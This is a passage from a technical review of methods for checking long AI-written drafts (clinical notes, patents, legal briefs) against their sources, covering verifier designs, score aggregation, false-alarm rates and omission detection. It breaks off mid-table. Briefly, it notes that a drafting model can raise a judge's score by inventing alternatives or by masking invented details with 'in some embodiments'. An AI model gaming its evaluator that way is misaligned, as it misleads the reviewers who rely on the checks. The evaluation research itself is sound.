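*LongDocFACTScore* (2023) therefore retrieves evidence separately for each sentence of the draft. It computes an embedding for every sentence in both texts, finds the $K$ source sentences most similar to the draft sentence, and adds the sentence before and the sentence after each one. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use the same rule with a window of adjustable width $w$. Let the source sentences be $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the draft sentences $y_1, \dots, y_m$. If the $k$-th most similar source sentence to $y_j$ is at position $i$, the snippet around it is

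$$z_{j,k} = (x_{i-w}, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_{i+w})$$

The scores for one sentence and for the whole draft are then

$$s(y_j) = \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} v(z_{j,k},\, y_j), \qquad S(x, y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s(y_j)$$

where $v$ is the verifier's score for how well a snippet supports the sentence. With $K = 5$ and $w = 1$, the verifier examines at most 15 source sentences for each draft sentence, however long the source is.

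Taking the maximum makes sense when the evidence is in a single snippet. Suppose a consultation mentions a dose once, and the draft reports it accurately. The snippet that contains the dose scores 0.95, and the other four, which concern something else, score 0.02 each. The maximum is 0.95, while the average is only 0.21.

If a sentence passes when any one of $K$ retrieved snippets is judged to support it, a single verifier error is enough to pass a false sentence. If the verifier wrongly accepts each irrelevant snippet with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is $1 - (1-q)^K$. With $q = 2\%$, this is about 10% for five snippets and 33% for twenty. Real errors are probably not independent, since neighboring snippets overlap and the same misleading phrase can cause several errors, but retrieving more snippets still increases the risk.

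Laban and colleagues noticed this sensitivity in their own method, which took the maximum score across all source sentences. Their second version sorts all the scores for a draft sentence into 50 bins, counts the scores in each bin, and learns from examples how much weight to give each count.

### Evidence in more than one place

The maximum also fails when no single snippet contains all the evidence. Yu and colleagues give the example of an answer stating that verified new users of a subscription service can get one seven-day extension of the free trial. One source sentence limits extensions to the free-trial plan, another limits them to new users who have verified their identity, and a third, two sentences later, gives the seven-day length. A verifier that receives only two neighboring sentences at a time never has enough evidence to support the claim.

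RT4CHART therefore checks every claim twice, first against overlapping windows of the source, normally 25 sentences long, and then against the whole source. The verdict from the windows serves only as a hint about where to look, and the model has to find its evidence again. In the subscription example, the second check clears a sound claim that the first had wrongly faulted. In tests on two datasets, the second check mainly caught more faulty answers, which suggests that it also overturned verdicts where one window had seemed to support a false claim. On one dataset, extra false alarms cancelled the benefit.

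Corrections within the source are even harder to handle. Suppose a doctor mentions 40 mg early in a consultation and changes it to 20 mg ten minutes later. A note that gives 40 mg passes under the maximum rule because the early passage supports it. An evaluator that also checks for contradictions will find one in this note, but it will also find one in a correct note that gives 20 mg. To get both cases right, the verifier must process the two passages together and treat the later one as replacing the earlier one.

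HallDetect deals with distance by splitting the source at five scales: the whole text, halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths. This gives at most 31 chunks, and the verifier checks each claim against all of them. The developers point out that the number of checks therefore doesn't grow with the source. But longer sources produce longer chunks. In a 10,000-word case file, even the smallest chunks are about 625 words, too long for an entailment model that reads 512 tokens at a time. HallDetect cuts off text that doesn't fit, so such a model would miss the end of every chunk.

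Retrieval matters least for short sources. An invention disclosure usually fits into one prompt for a current language model, but a court file may not.

### How verifiers decided before 2025

Researchers built several kinds of verifier before large language models became cheap enough for routine use. They differ in how they handle a simple error, such as a draft that says a valve closes above 8 bar when the source says 3 bar.

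*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) presents QAGS, a method that checks a draft by question answering. A program picks "8 bar" from the draft and generates the question "At what pressure does the valve close?" The answer in the source is "3 bar", and the mismatch identifies the exact words at fault. The result depends on which questions the program generates. A draft that confuses closing with opening will pass if none of the questions covers that point. Some questions, such as "What can occur over several days?", are also too vague to answer, and later systems filter these out.

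BARTScore (2021) uses the likelihood of the draft given the source. A language model reads the source and then computes how probable each token of the draft is:

$$\mathrm{BARTScore}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\, x)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the draft. After reading "3 bar", the model should find "8" improbable. But if this lowers the log-probability of one token from −0.5 to −6 in a 20-token sentence, the average falls by less than 0.3. An accurate but unusual phrase can lower it just as much. The score also gives no reason, so a reviewer can't tell a wrong number from odd wording.

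SummaC, the method of Laban and colleagues, uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each source sentence entails each draft sentence. It takes the highest probability for each draft sentence and averages these. An entailment model should give "8 bar" a high probability of contradiction, but the standard version of SummaC uses only the entailment probabilities, so it treats a contradicted sentence the same as one that the source doesn't mention.

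From 2023, researchers trained models specifically for this check. AlignScore learned from a mixture of entailment, question-answering and summarization data. It scores each claim in the draft against chunks of the source, keeps the highest score for each claim, and averages those scores. The models in *MiniCheck* learned partly from 14,000 artificial examples. To make one type of example, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, so that the two together support the fact but neither does alone, and then wrote a document that included all the sentences. It then wrote another version without one of the sentences, which no longer supports the claim. Training on such pairs helps a model combine evidence and detect when part of it is missing. The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and cost about 400 times less to run than GPT-4.

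### Designs from 2026

HallDetect, published in August 2026, divides the work between two kinds of model. A language model of 7 to 9 billion parameters extracts the claims, and an entailment model of 435 million parameters checks them. For each claim $c$, HallDetect looks for the chunk $z$ that best supports it and, separately, the chunk that most strongly contradicts it:

$$s(c) = \max_{z} P_{\text{entail}}(z, c) - \max_{z} P_{\text{contradict}}(z, c)$$

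Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with a news story about a transit plan and made-up but typical probabilities. The summary states that the mayor opposed the plan. The highest probability of support is 0.18 and the highest probability of contradiction is 0.86, so the claim scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. The contradicting sentence reports only that the mayor expected shorter commutes, which doesn't strictly rule out opposition. Entailment models usually learn from human labels that reflect what a reader would normally infer, and a lawyer may want a stricter standard.

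Taking the maximum over up to 31 chunks increases both types of error, because each additional chunk is another chance of false support or false contradiction. But HallDetect runs on a single consumer graphics card, which suits a law firm that can't send a disclosure to an outside service. Its developers have not yet compared it with MiniCheck, the closest existing method, and they call that comparison the most important next experiment.

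Yu and colleagues use a prompted language model at every step. Their system returns a verdict for each claim, together with the source sentences that support or contradict it. They also asked the same model, GPT-4o mini, to find all the faults in an answer with a single prompt. This recognized faulty answers nearly as well as the full pipeline but was much worse at locating the faulty words, with an F1 of 0.08 against 0.40. GPT-4o mini is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the pipeline's advantage may be smaller with those.

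Recent evaluators for patents leave most of the comparison to one LLM judge. Yoo and Pan prompt their judge to go through the source and the draft element by element and note anything invented, distorted or missing before giving a score. A judge that reads both texts in full can connect distant passages without retrieval. However, unlike a list of claims and verdicts, this approach leaves no record that the judge checked every statement.

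### Combining the verdicts

Suppose a clinical note contains 20 statements. Nineteen of them score 0.95, and one, the dose of a drug, scores 0.10. The mean is 0.91, which looks like an excellent note. In a longer document with the same single fault, it's higher still:

| Rule | 19 statements at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 299 statements at 0.95, one at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.94 |
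| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The mean measures how much of the draft has support, which is useful for comparing systems but a poor guide to whether a doctor can sign the note. It also rewards omission. In Laban and colleagues' example, the three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.67. Deleting the unsupported sentence raises the mean to 0.985, and deleting a true but hard-to-verify sentence would also raise it.

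Scoring a draft by its lowest-scoring statement catches a single wrong dose, but it also means that one mistake by the verifier can fail the whole draft. If the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of sound statements, independently of one another, a flawless note of 20 statements has an 18% chance of failing, and a flawless specification of 300 statements has a 95% chance. Yu and colleagues' rule, which flags an answer if any claim lacks support, has the same weakness.

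HallDetect's rule is asymmetric. If any claim scores zero or less, the draft gets the worst possible score. Otherwise the score depends on the geometric mean:

$$H = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } s(c_i) \le 0 \\[4pt] 1 - \big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} s(c_i)\big)^{1/n} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

HallDetect flags the draft when $H$ is at least 0.5. If we ignore its limit of ten claims, the result for the clinical note depends on why the dose scored badly. If the source gives a different dose, the probability of contradiction should be much higher than the probability of support, and the negative score flags the note. If the source gives no dose, both probabilities may be close to zero. With 0.06 for support and 0.02 for contradiction, the claim scores 0.04. The geometric mean of all 20 scores is then 0.81, so $H$ is 0.19 and the note passes.

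Oukelmoun and colleagues argue that the geometric mean already favors flagging, because small values lower it more than they would an ordinary mean. The effect is weak in a draft of twenty claims. If nineteen score 0.95, the remaining score, if positive, would have to be below about 0.000003 for the note to be flagged. In practice, then, the result depends on whether any claim's score is negative. The rule should work well for contradictions, but for invented details the outcome depends on a small difference between two low probabilities. In the transit example, the summary invents underground parking for the new stations. HallDetect flags it because a sentence about bus routes happens to get a contradiction probability of 0.21, while the highest support probability is 0.06.

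For a long draft, a list of failed claims with the evidence for each is more useful than any single number. A reviewer can go through ten doubtful statements in a few minutes, starting with those where an error would do the most harm. If a team needs an automatic pass mark, it can set a strict limit for doses, measurements and names, and use the mean for the rest.

### Material that the source does not state

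A patent application, unlike a summary, has to contain more than its source supports. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts applications from technical reports and is instructed to add material the reports don't contain. Typical additions are alternative designs and parameters, hardware and software versions, optional steps, and variations that would stop a competitor from avoiding the patent with a small change. Attorneys add such material before filing because an applicant cannot safely add it afterwards.

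Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define the two possible standards in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. The strict standard flags an answer if it contains any claim for which the source doesn't give sufficient evidence. The lenient one flags it only if the source contradicts a claim, or if a specific claim, such as a date or a number, is false. A true addition that the source doesn't mention therefore fails the strict standard but passes the lenient one. An entailment model can't settle which result is right, because its only inputs are the source and the claim.

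Valjakka and colleagues tested both the strict and the lenient standard on 900 short model answers ($x$) to general-knowledge questions. Human annotators had applied the lenient standard. LLM judges with a strict prompt produced mostly false alarms, and a lenient prompt brought their verdicts closer to the annotators' for most combinations of judge and answering model. Valjakka and colleagues add that the strict standard is often right for summaries. In a patent application or a legal brief, some statements need the strict standard and others the lenient one.

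You and Guo (2025), in *PlainQAFact*, check plain-language summaries of medical research, using different sources for different types of sentence. Writers of these summaries often add definitions and background for lay readers. In 200 human-written summaries, 44% of the sentences were such explanations, and about two-thirds of those had no matching sentence in the scientific abstract. PlainQAFact first classifies each sentence as a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation. It then generates questions from the sentence and looks for the answers. For a simplification, it searches only the abstract. For an explanation, it also searches medical textbooks and a clinical reference work, so it can confirm a correct definition of "bronchodilator" that the abstract lacks.

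The classification is a weak point. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately on sentence type, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. If the classifier mistakes a false statement about the study for background, the statement is also checked against a textbook, which may appear to support it.

Outside knowledge also can't settle whether a variant belongs in a patent. A textbook may show that titanium makes good springs, but not that the inventor thought of using it. US patent law requires the application to show that the inventor possessed the claimed invention, and Yoo and Pan have their judge assess this separately from the technical comparison. Koike-Akino and colleagues' judge keeps the application and the technical report separate, and a detail that appears only in the report does not count as support for a patent claim. In one sample assessment, the judge gave a draft 5 out of 10 for readiness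 to file, partly because of doubts about whether certain features came from the inventors.

The judge seems to have detected these features because the draft included a statement that they had arisen during drafting. The judge compares an application with the technical report only if a user supplies the report. Without the report, it would have no way to tell an inventor's own variant from one that the drafting model made up. The judge also rewards drafts for including alternatives, so a drafting model can raise its score by inventing them.

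Inventors sometimes list variants themselves. The disclosures that Jiang and colleagues generated have a section for optional ones, and an evaluator can check those like any other fact. Taken together, these approaches suggest a different test for each kind of statement in a patent draft:

| Kind of statement | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fact or test result about the invention | "The valve closes above 3 bar" | The source supports it |
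| General background | "Steel springs soften when hot" | Reliable outside material supports it, and the source does not contradict it |
| Variant | "The spring may be titanium" | The source lists it, or it fits the source and the inventor confirms it |
| Boilerplate | "These examples are not limiting" | It matches the accepted wording and suits this application |

A legal brief needs a similar division between statements of fact, which the case file must support, and statements of law, which need checking against the statutes and decisions the brief cites.

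If the step that splits a draft into statements changes "the spring may be titanium" to "the spring is titanium", a permitted variant will look like a fabricated fact about the invention. A drafting model can also make an invented detail look permissible by adding "in some embodiments". When the source doesn't mention a variant, the evaluator should add it to a list of questions for the inventor instead of passing or failing it.

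## How reliable are these checks when source and draft are long?

Length can make a claim-by-claim check less reliable in two ways. The verifier has to search a larger source for evidence, which can make its verdict on each claim less accurate. The draft also contains more claims, so even a verifier that rarely makes mistakes will make at least one in most long documents.

Few studies measure how accurate these checks are on long documents, because experts would have to check hundreds of statements by hand. Mujahid and colleagues instead tested consistency, since a sound metric should give the same score to two summaries that mean the same thing. They had a language model reword human-written summaries without changing their meaning, then compared the scores before and after.

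### Edits that should leave the score unchanged

The summaries came from three datasets: science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and answers to research questions based on several computer-science papers. The sources average about 6,100, 10,800 and 14,700 tokens, respectively. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways. It paraphrased the text, simplified long sentences, swapped in synonyms, used a narrower vocabulary, shortened the whole summary, inserted an unrelated sentence from the source, and turned statements into equivalent negatives ("expensive" becomes "not inexpensive").

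The six metrics all predate 2025. They were BARTScore, both versions of SummaC, AlignScore, a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model, and UniEval, a model trained to answer questions about a text's qualities, including whether it agrees with its source. These are the average scores for the legal summaries after some of the edits:

| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negation |
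|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| SummaC, first version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, second version | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Paraphrasing alone cut AlignScore's average on legal text from 0.52 to 0.38. On fiction and science it fell by only 0.01 or 0.02, but those scores started at about 0.2 and had less room to fall. Averages also understate the problem, because rises on some summaries cancel falls on others. When Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of each change regardless of direction, scores still changed most on legal text, and AlignScore changed more than the other metrics. UniEval and MiniCheck scores stayed fairly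 stable under every edit except negation.

Some of these changes are reasonable, because an average over sentences shifts when a sentence is dropped or one is copied in from the source. The synonym and paraphrase columns are therefore a fairer test.

The drop after negation is the largest in the study, and it appears in all three datasets for both UniEval and MiniCheck. But the lower scores may be partly justified. The researchers used an entailment model to compare each edited summary with the original, and it found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the sentences in negated summaries, against about 5% at most for any other edit. They suggest that a negated sentence can look contradictory alone while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. That doesn't explain one of their examples, in which the original says that certain models learn from observations of fluid dynamics and the edited version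 says they do not. GPT-4o reversed the meaning there, and a good metric should lower the score. The negation result is therefore weaker evidence against the metrics than the paraphrase result.

Even the unedited fiction summaries by expert writers averaged only 0.56 on MiniCheck and 0.18 on AlignScore. A team that rejected every draft below 0.5 would reject a lot of good work, and the right threshold for court judgments would be wrong for stories.

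### Wider snippets and scattered evidence

Five of the metrics scored each summary sentence against retrieved snippets of the source, using the maximum rule. Mujahid and colleagues varied snippet size from the retrieved sentence alone ($w = 0$) to that sentence plus two neighbors on each side ($w = 2$). On legal text, AlignScore rose from 0.36 to 0.64, and MiniCheck, which they also ran on snippets for this comparison, rose from 0.47 to 0.60. Both versions of SummaC hardly changed, probably because they compare one pair of sentences at a time and so can't combine evidence from neighboring sentences.

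In the main test, MiniCheck gave the same legal summaries a score of 0.84. This version accepts 32,000 tokens, so the likely reason is that it received the whole judgment. If so, a verifier that can accept the full source should usually be given all of it.

Higher scores are a good sign only if the summaries were accurate, as they presumably were. The study included no summaries with known errors, so it can't show whether wider snippets also raise the scores of false sentences.

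Mujahid and colleagues also looked at which sentences scored badly. For each summary sentence $y_j$, they computed its average similarity to all $n$ sentences of the source:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(y_j, x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(\mathbf{e}(y_j),\, \mathbf{e}(x_i)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is a sentence's embedding. A high value means that the sentence resembles many parts of the source. One of the legal summaries concerns a Greek conscientious objector who asked to do civilian service. It states that two civilian members of the board that interviewed him were absent and had no replacements, which a verifier can confirm from a single passage. It also states that he lacked the necessary procedural safeguards. That sentence summarizes the court's reasoning about the board, the minister and the appeal court, so it resembles many passages, but no single one proves it.

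On legal text and fiction, sentences that resembled more parts of the source got lower scores. AlignScore and BARTScore fell most sharply, while MiniCheck and UniEval were steadier. The trend reversed for many metrics on the science dataset, where the source consists of several papers. A sentence there may resemble many parts of the source because several papers make the same point, and any one of them is enough to support it. A case file is likely to contain both kinds of sentence, such as one giving a date that several witnesses confirm and one stating a finding of negligence that rests on evidence from across the file.

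### How often do LLM verifiers agree with people?

Many current systems use an LLM judge as the verifier, and it too needs the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested one judge on 320 faulty and 312 correct summary sentences. When it was given the article, the judge stopped flagging correct sentences. The judge also did better with the source document on all eleven datasets in a collection of such checks.

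Even with the right evidence, an LLM judge can apply a looser standard than an expert. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark for AI systems that write cited reports on computer-science questions. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists the claims in each section of a report and decides whether excerpts from the cited papers support them. In a first comparison, experts chose which claims to assess and often picked different ones from the judge. A follow-up study therefore gave 15 researchers 80 claims the judge had listed, along with the cited excerpts, and asked them to mark a claim as fully supported only if the excerpts supported every part of it.

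The researchers and the judge agreed on 69% of the claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge passed a claim that the researcher would not have passed. By these figures, the judge was too lenient on about 26% of all claims and too strict on about 5%. The excerpts were short, so a long source did not cause these disagreements.

The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Excluding Elicit's claims raised agreement from 69% to 75%, and agreement on whether an individual citation supported its claim rose from 75% to 81%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that unclear claims caused much of the disagreement. The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because the 69% is based on only 80 claims and has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Unedited drafts also contain unclear sentences, and a verifier has to deal with them.

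*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) found errors mostly in the other direction, with the checker rejecting correct claims. The study re-ran five methods for training models to make fewer false statements and scored the models' answers with VeriScore, a pipeline that extracts claims and checks each one against ten web search results. Two of the researchers also labeled 300 of the claims by hand, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, their labels matched VeriScore's verdicts on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

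The two human annotators agreed on only 78% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, so some of the disagreement with VeriScore reflects how hard the task is. But the verdicts that most need checking are the claims Gemini passed and the claims VeriScore rejected. A team can't assume which type of error its verifier makes, so it needs to check a sample of both passed and failed claims.

### Does the same draft get the same score twice?

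Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same set of answers, and the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. The answers were fairly short, with fewer than 30 claims on average for the untrained model. In a long specification, the extraction step has many more chances to merge two claims, split one or skip a sentence. An unchanged draft close to a pass mark could therefore pass on one run and fail on the next.

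The choice of evidence had a much larger effect. The team rechecked the biographies with the same verifier, using each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. For the untrained model, the share of supported claims fell from 35% to 14%.

By comparison, the four training methods that still produced long answers scored between 28% and 34% with web search, a spread of about 6 points, while changing the evidence lowered each score by about 20 points. It also changed the ranking, moving two methods from slightly below the untrained model to above it.

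Checking a draft against a fixed source avoids the randomness of a web search, but someone still has to decide what the source includes. A patent attorney may have the inventor's disclosure, a set of figures, some emails and notes from a phone call. If the verifier receives only the disclosure, it will flag every true statement that came only from the call as unsupported. Two drafting tools are comparable only if the evaluator checks their drafts against the same files.

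### Whole documents and single segments

Giving a judge the whole draft at once also has a drawback. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, a study from Amazon, Domhan and Zhu asked LLMs to list the errors in translations. They presented the same translations as segments of one or a few sentences (averaging about 100 tokens, including the source), as whole documents (about 500 tokens), and as groups of five documents joined together (about 2,700 tokens). Ideally, the judge would list the same errors each time.

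The models listed far fewer errors per document as the input grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens of error reports for a whole document, but about 1,000 in total when it received the same document segment by segment. Domhan and Zhu suggest that models rarely encounter tasks that call for such long answers. In a large collection of chatbot conversations, 99% of responses were shorter than 516 tokens.

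Longer inputs also made Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o less accurate at judging which of two translation systems was better. Shorter error lists alone would not have shown that the judges had got worse, since the omitted items could have been trivial or wrong. Asking for a single quality score alongside the errors did not solve the problem, and showing the judges five worked examples of similar length helped very little.

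The most practical remedy was to give the judge both full texts but ask about one sentence of the translation at a time. The judge can then use distant context, for instance to find what a pronoun refers to, but each answer stays short. With this method, the number of errors found was nearly the same at all three lengths, and the marked passages matched those of human annotators more closely in long texts. For the five-document inputs, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at ranking systems rose from 72.6% to 86.6%, but the run took 156 minutes instead of 46.

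Fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 43,000 annotated examples of different lengths also made it more consistent. Where fine-tuning is available, Domhan and Zhu prefer it to judging the translation one sentence at a time, because that method can't detect when a whole source sentence is missing.

A source-anchored evaluator can use the same approach by keeping the full disclosure in the prompt and asking about one claim at a time. A judge that must report every fault in a patent description in one answer may well stop before it has listed them all. Five joined documents were only about a quarter as long as the average granted patent in Jiang and colleagues' data.

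### Do newer models still miss errors in long texts?

The Amazon experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. Studies from 2026 show that finding errors remains difficult, but they do not repeat the comparison between segments and whole documents.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. Some errors were simple, such as an impossible date, while others required comparing distant passages, such as growth given as 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in a table. As documents grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words, the F1 score for finding the errors fell from 40% to 17%.

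This is the clearest recent evidence of a length effect, although the models tested, including GPT-4o and Qwen3, were already old by August 2026. The test also differs from a check against a source, because the judge had to find contradictions within one document or rely on its own knowledge. A finding counted only if the judge also named the correct type of error.

He and colleagues also tested people, who reached an overall F1 of 64%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that required reasoning across the document, while people found 44%. But it scored lower than people on these errors because only 28% of its reports were correct, compared with 85% of theirs.

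HaluCheck, a benchmark from November 2026, covers some much newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these and older models such as Llama 3.1 8B, 14 in all, on material with planted errors, where a guess would be right half the time. Some of the material is short factual text, such as a Wikipedia paragraph with a wrong date. The rest is records of an AI agent's work, including the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its calls to software tools and the results. In one example, a database returns an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports it as 8.

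| Material | Best accuracy, English | Best accuracy, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual text | 85% | 84% |
| Agent records | 72% | 65% |

Locating an error was harder than detecting that a text contained one. For short texts, the best F1 for marking the faulty words was 73% in English and 70% in Chinese. In the Chinese agent records, GPT-5.4 did no better than chance at telling faulty records from sound ones.

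The agent records are longer, up to about 8,000 tokens, and they also require a model to compare statements with material in front of it, whereas the short texts require it to recall facts about the world. Comparing statements with given material is closer to checking a draft against its source, so the weak results are relevant even if length explains only part of them. Some of the test items were also faulty. In a sample they inspected, Qiu and colleagues judged only 84% of the planted errors in the Chinese agent records to be valid, compared with 92% in the English ones.

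In *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, even Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of only about 0.5 when marking faulty passages. The benchmark doesn't vary length either, so it is unknown how much the length effect has shrunk in current models. A team can measure the effect in its own judge by running the judge on the same 20 drafts, whole and in segments, and comparing the lists of errors.

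### False flags in a long draft

Suppose a verifier wrongly flags each sound claim with probability $f$, and its mistakes are independent of one another. For a flawless draft with $n$ claims,

$$\text{average number of false flags} = nf, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If a checker wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, a draft with 200 supported claims will get four false flags on average and has a 98% chance of getting at least one.

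| Claims in a flawless draft | Average false flags at 2% | At least one, at 2% | At least one, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 33% | 2% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% | 18% |
| 1,800 | 36 | nearly 100% | 83% |

The last row corresponds to a 7,000-word patent specification with as many claims per word as the *MiniCheck* biographies. A rule that fails any draft with even one flagged claim is therefore useless at this length. For a flawless draft of 200 claims to pass such a rule 95% of the time, the verifier could wrongly flag at most about one sound claim in 3,900. Hwang and colleagues' judge was too strict on about 5% of all claims, which suggests that even a 2% rate of wrong flags is optimistic.

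In practice, a verifier's errors cluster. If it misreads an abbreviation, it may wrongly flag every claim that contains the abbreviation. The average is still four false flags per draft, but more drafts have none and a few have many, so the chance that a draft has at least one is lower than 98%.

Allowing a few flags doesn't fix the rule. With 200 claims and $f = 2\%$, a limit of seven flags lets 95% of flawless drafts through. If one claim gives the wrong dose of a drug, and the verifier detects a false claim 80% of the time, the draft exceeds the limit only about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for a flawless one, because detecting the error adds just one flag to the false ones.

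The share of flags that are correct depends on how common errors are. If a share $e$ of the claims is false and the verifier detects a false claim with probability $d$, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{ed}{ed + (1-e)f}$$

With $e = 1\%$, $d = 80\%$ and $f = 2\%$, this is 29%. As drafting models improve and $e$ falls, a larger share of the flags from a verifier of the same quality will be false alarms.

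A second verifier can recheck the flagged claims. If it made mistakes as often as the first but independently, the false-alarm rate would fall from 2% to 0.04%, and only 8% of error-free 200-claim drafts would have any claims flagged. But the detection rate would fall from 80% to 64%, because both verifiers would have to catch each error. Two language models also tend to make mistakes on the same passages, so false alarms would fall by less than this.

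All of these calculations need a false-alarm rate measured on the kind of document being checked. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which looks for information missing from clinical notes, found that detection and false alarms both rose steeply when its judges moved from a benchmark to real notes from commercial vendors. A pass mark set on the benchmark would therefore have been wrong for the real notes.

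For a single long draft, a reviewer should check each flagged claim, and only a confirmed error should fail the draft. This applies even to a short list of critical items. A discharge letter with 15 doses has a 26% chance of at least one false flag at $f = 2\%$, but a doctor can check one dose against the record in a minute. Claims that aren't flagged may still be false. If a draft contains five false claims and the verifier detects each with probability 80%, it finds all five only about a third of the time.

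Comparing two drafting systems is easier, because random errors average out. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, false flags would typically shift the share of claims flagged by about 0.14 percentage points across 50 drafts of 200 claims each, so a one-point difference between systems would be meaningful. The comparison should use the share of claims flagged rather than the number, since longer drafts get more flags. It would still be unfair if the verifier wrongly flagged one system's phrasing more often than the other's, as AlignScore might if one system paraphrased legal text heavily.

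## How can an evaluator find what a draft has left out?

Checking a draft claim by claim can't reveal an omission, because the check starts from statements in the draft and a missing fact leaves no statement to check. A clinical note that consists only of the sentence "The patient has a cough" has perfect support if the patient does have a cough, even if it leaves out a severe allergy. Support and coverage are different fractions:

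$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{claims in the draft that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the draft}} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{required facts that the draft contains}}{\text{all required facts in the source}}$$

An evaluator can count the claims in a draft, but to measure coverage it first needs a list of the required facts. Sources rarely come with such a list.

Omissions are also common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites three audits of AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. People checked the notes, and omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors they found.

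### Why models miss missing text

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* connects the problem to a general weakness of language models, which Fu and colleagues documented in 2025 with a test called AbsenceBench. They gave models an original document and an edited copy. The models found inserted text with an F1 between 86% and 99.5%, depending on the type of document, but their scores for deleted text were 56.9% lower on average. Fu and colleagues explain that a transformer relates tokens to one another, and a deleted passage has no tokens to relate to. When they put a placeholder wherever text was missing, the models recovered much of the loss. An evaluator can't do this, since it would have to know already where text was missing.

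People may be no worse at catching omissions than false statements. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements.

### 500 pairs of clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* introduces 500 pairs of clinical notes to measure the weakness in LLM judges. One note in each pair is complete, and the other is a copy with a single planted error. The copy lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered statement in the other 202. All the consultations are acted or fictional.

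Removing a fact from a note was difficult. The researchers had a model list the facts in each transcript. The clinicians' notes often disagreed with the transcript, so the researchers corrected them to match the list, then located every mention of each fact. About a third of the facts appeared more than once, often in the patient's history and again in the doctor's reasoning. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by models from two different families. Most of the others failed because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

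The eight judge designs come from combining three two-way choices. The prompt covers either support alone or both support and completeness. The judge gives either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It answers either once or eight times, and the researchers average the eight answers after moving extreme values closer to the rest. All eight designs use the same GPT model with reasoning switched off and a tight limit on answer length, to match the budgets typical of deployed evaluators.

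For each pair, the researchers compared the judge's scores $s$ for the two notes, and counted a tie as half:

$$D = P\big(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{complete}}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{complete}}\big)$$

A judge that always gives both notes the same score therefore gets 50%, the same as one that guesses. The last two columns below show how often each design flagged a note without a second note to compare it with.

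| Prompt asks about | Answer | Times asked | $D$, added or altered | $D$, omitted | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 90.4% | 50.9% | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 91.1% | 54.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 94.4% | 58.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 79.2% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
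| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 86.9% | 59.1% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
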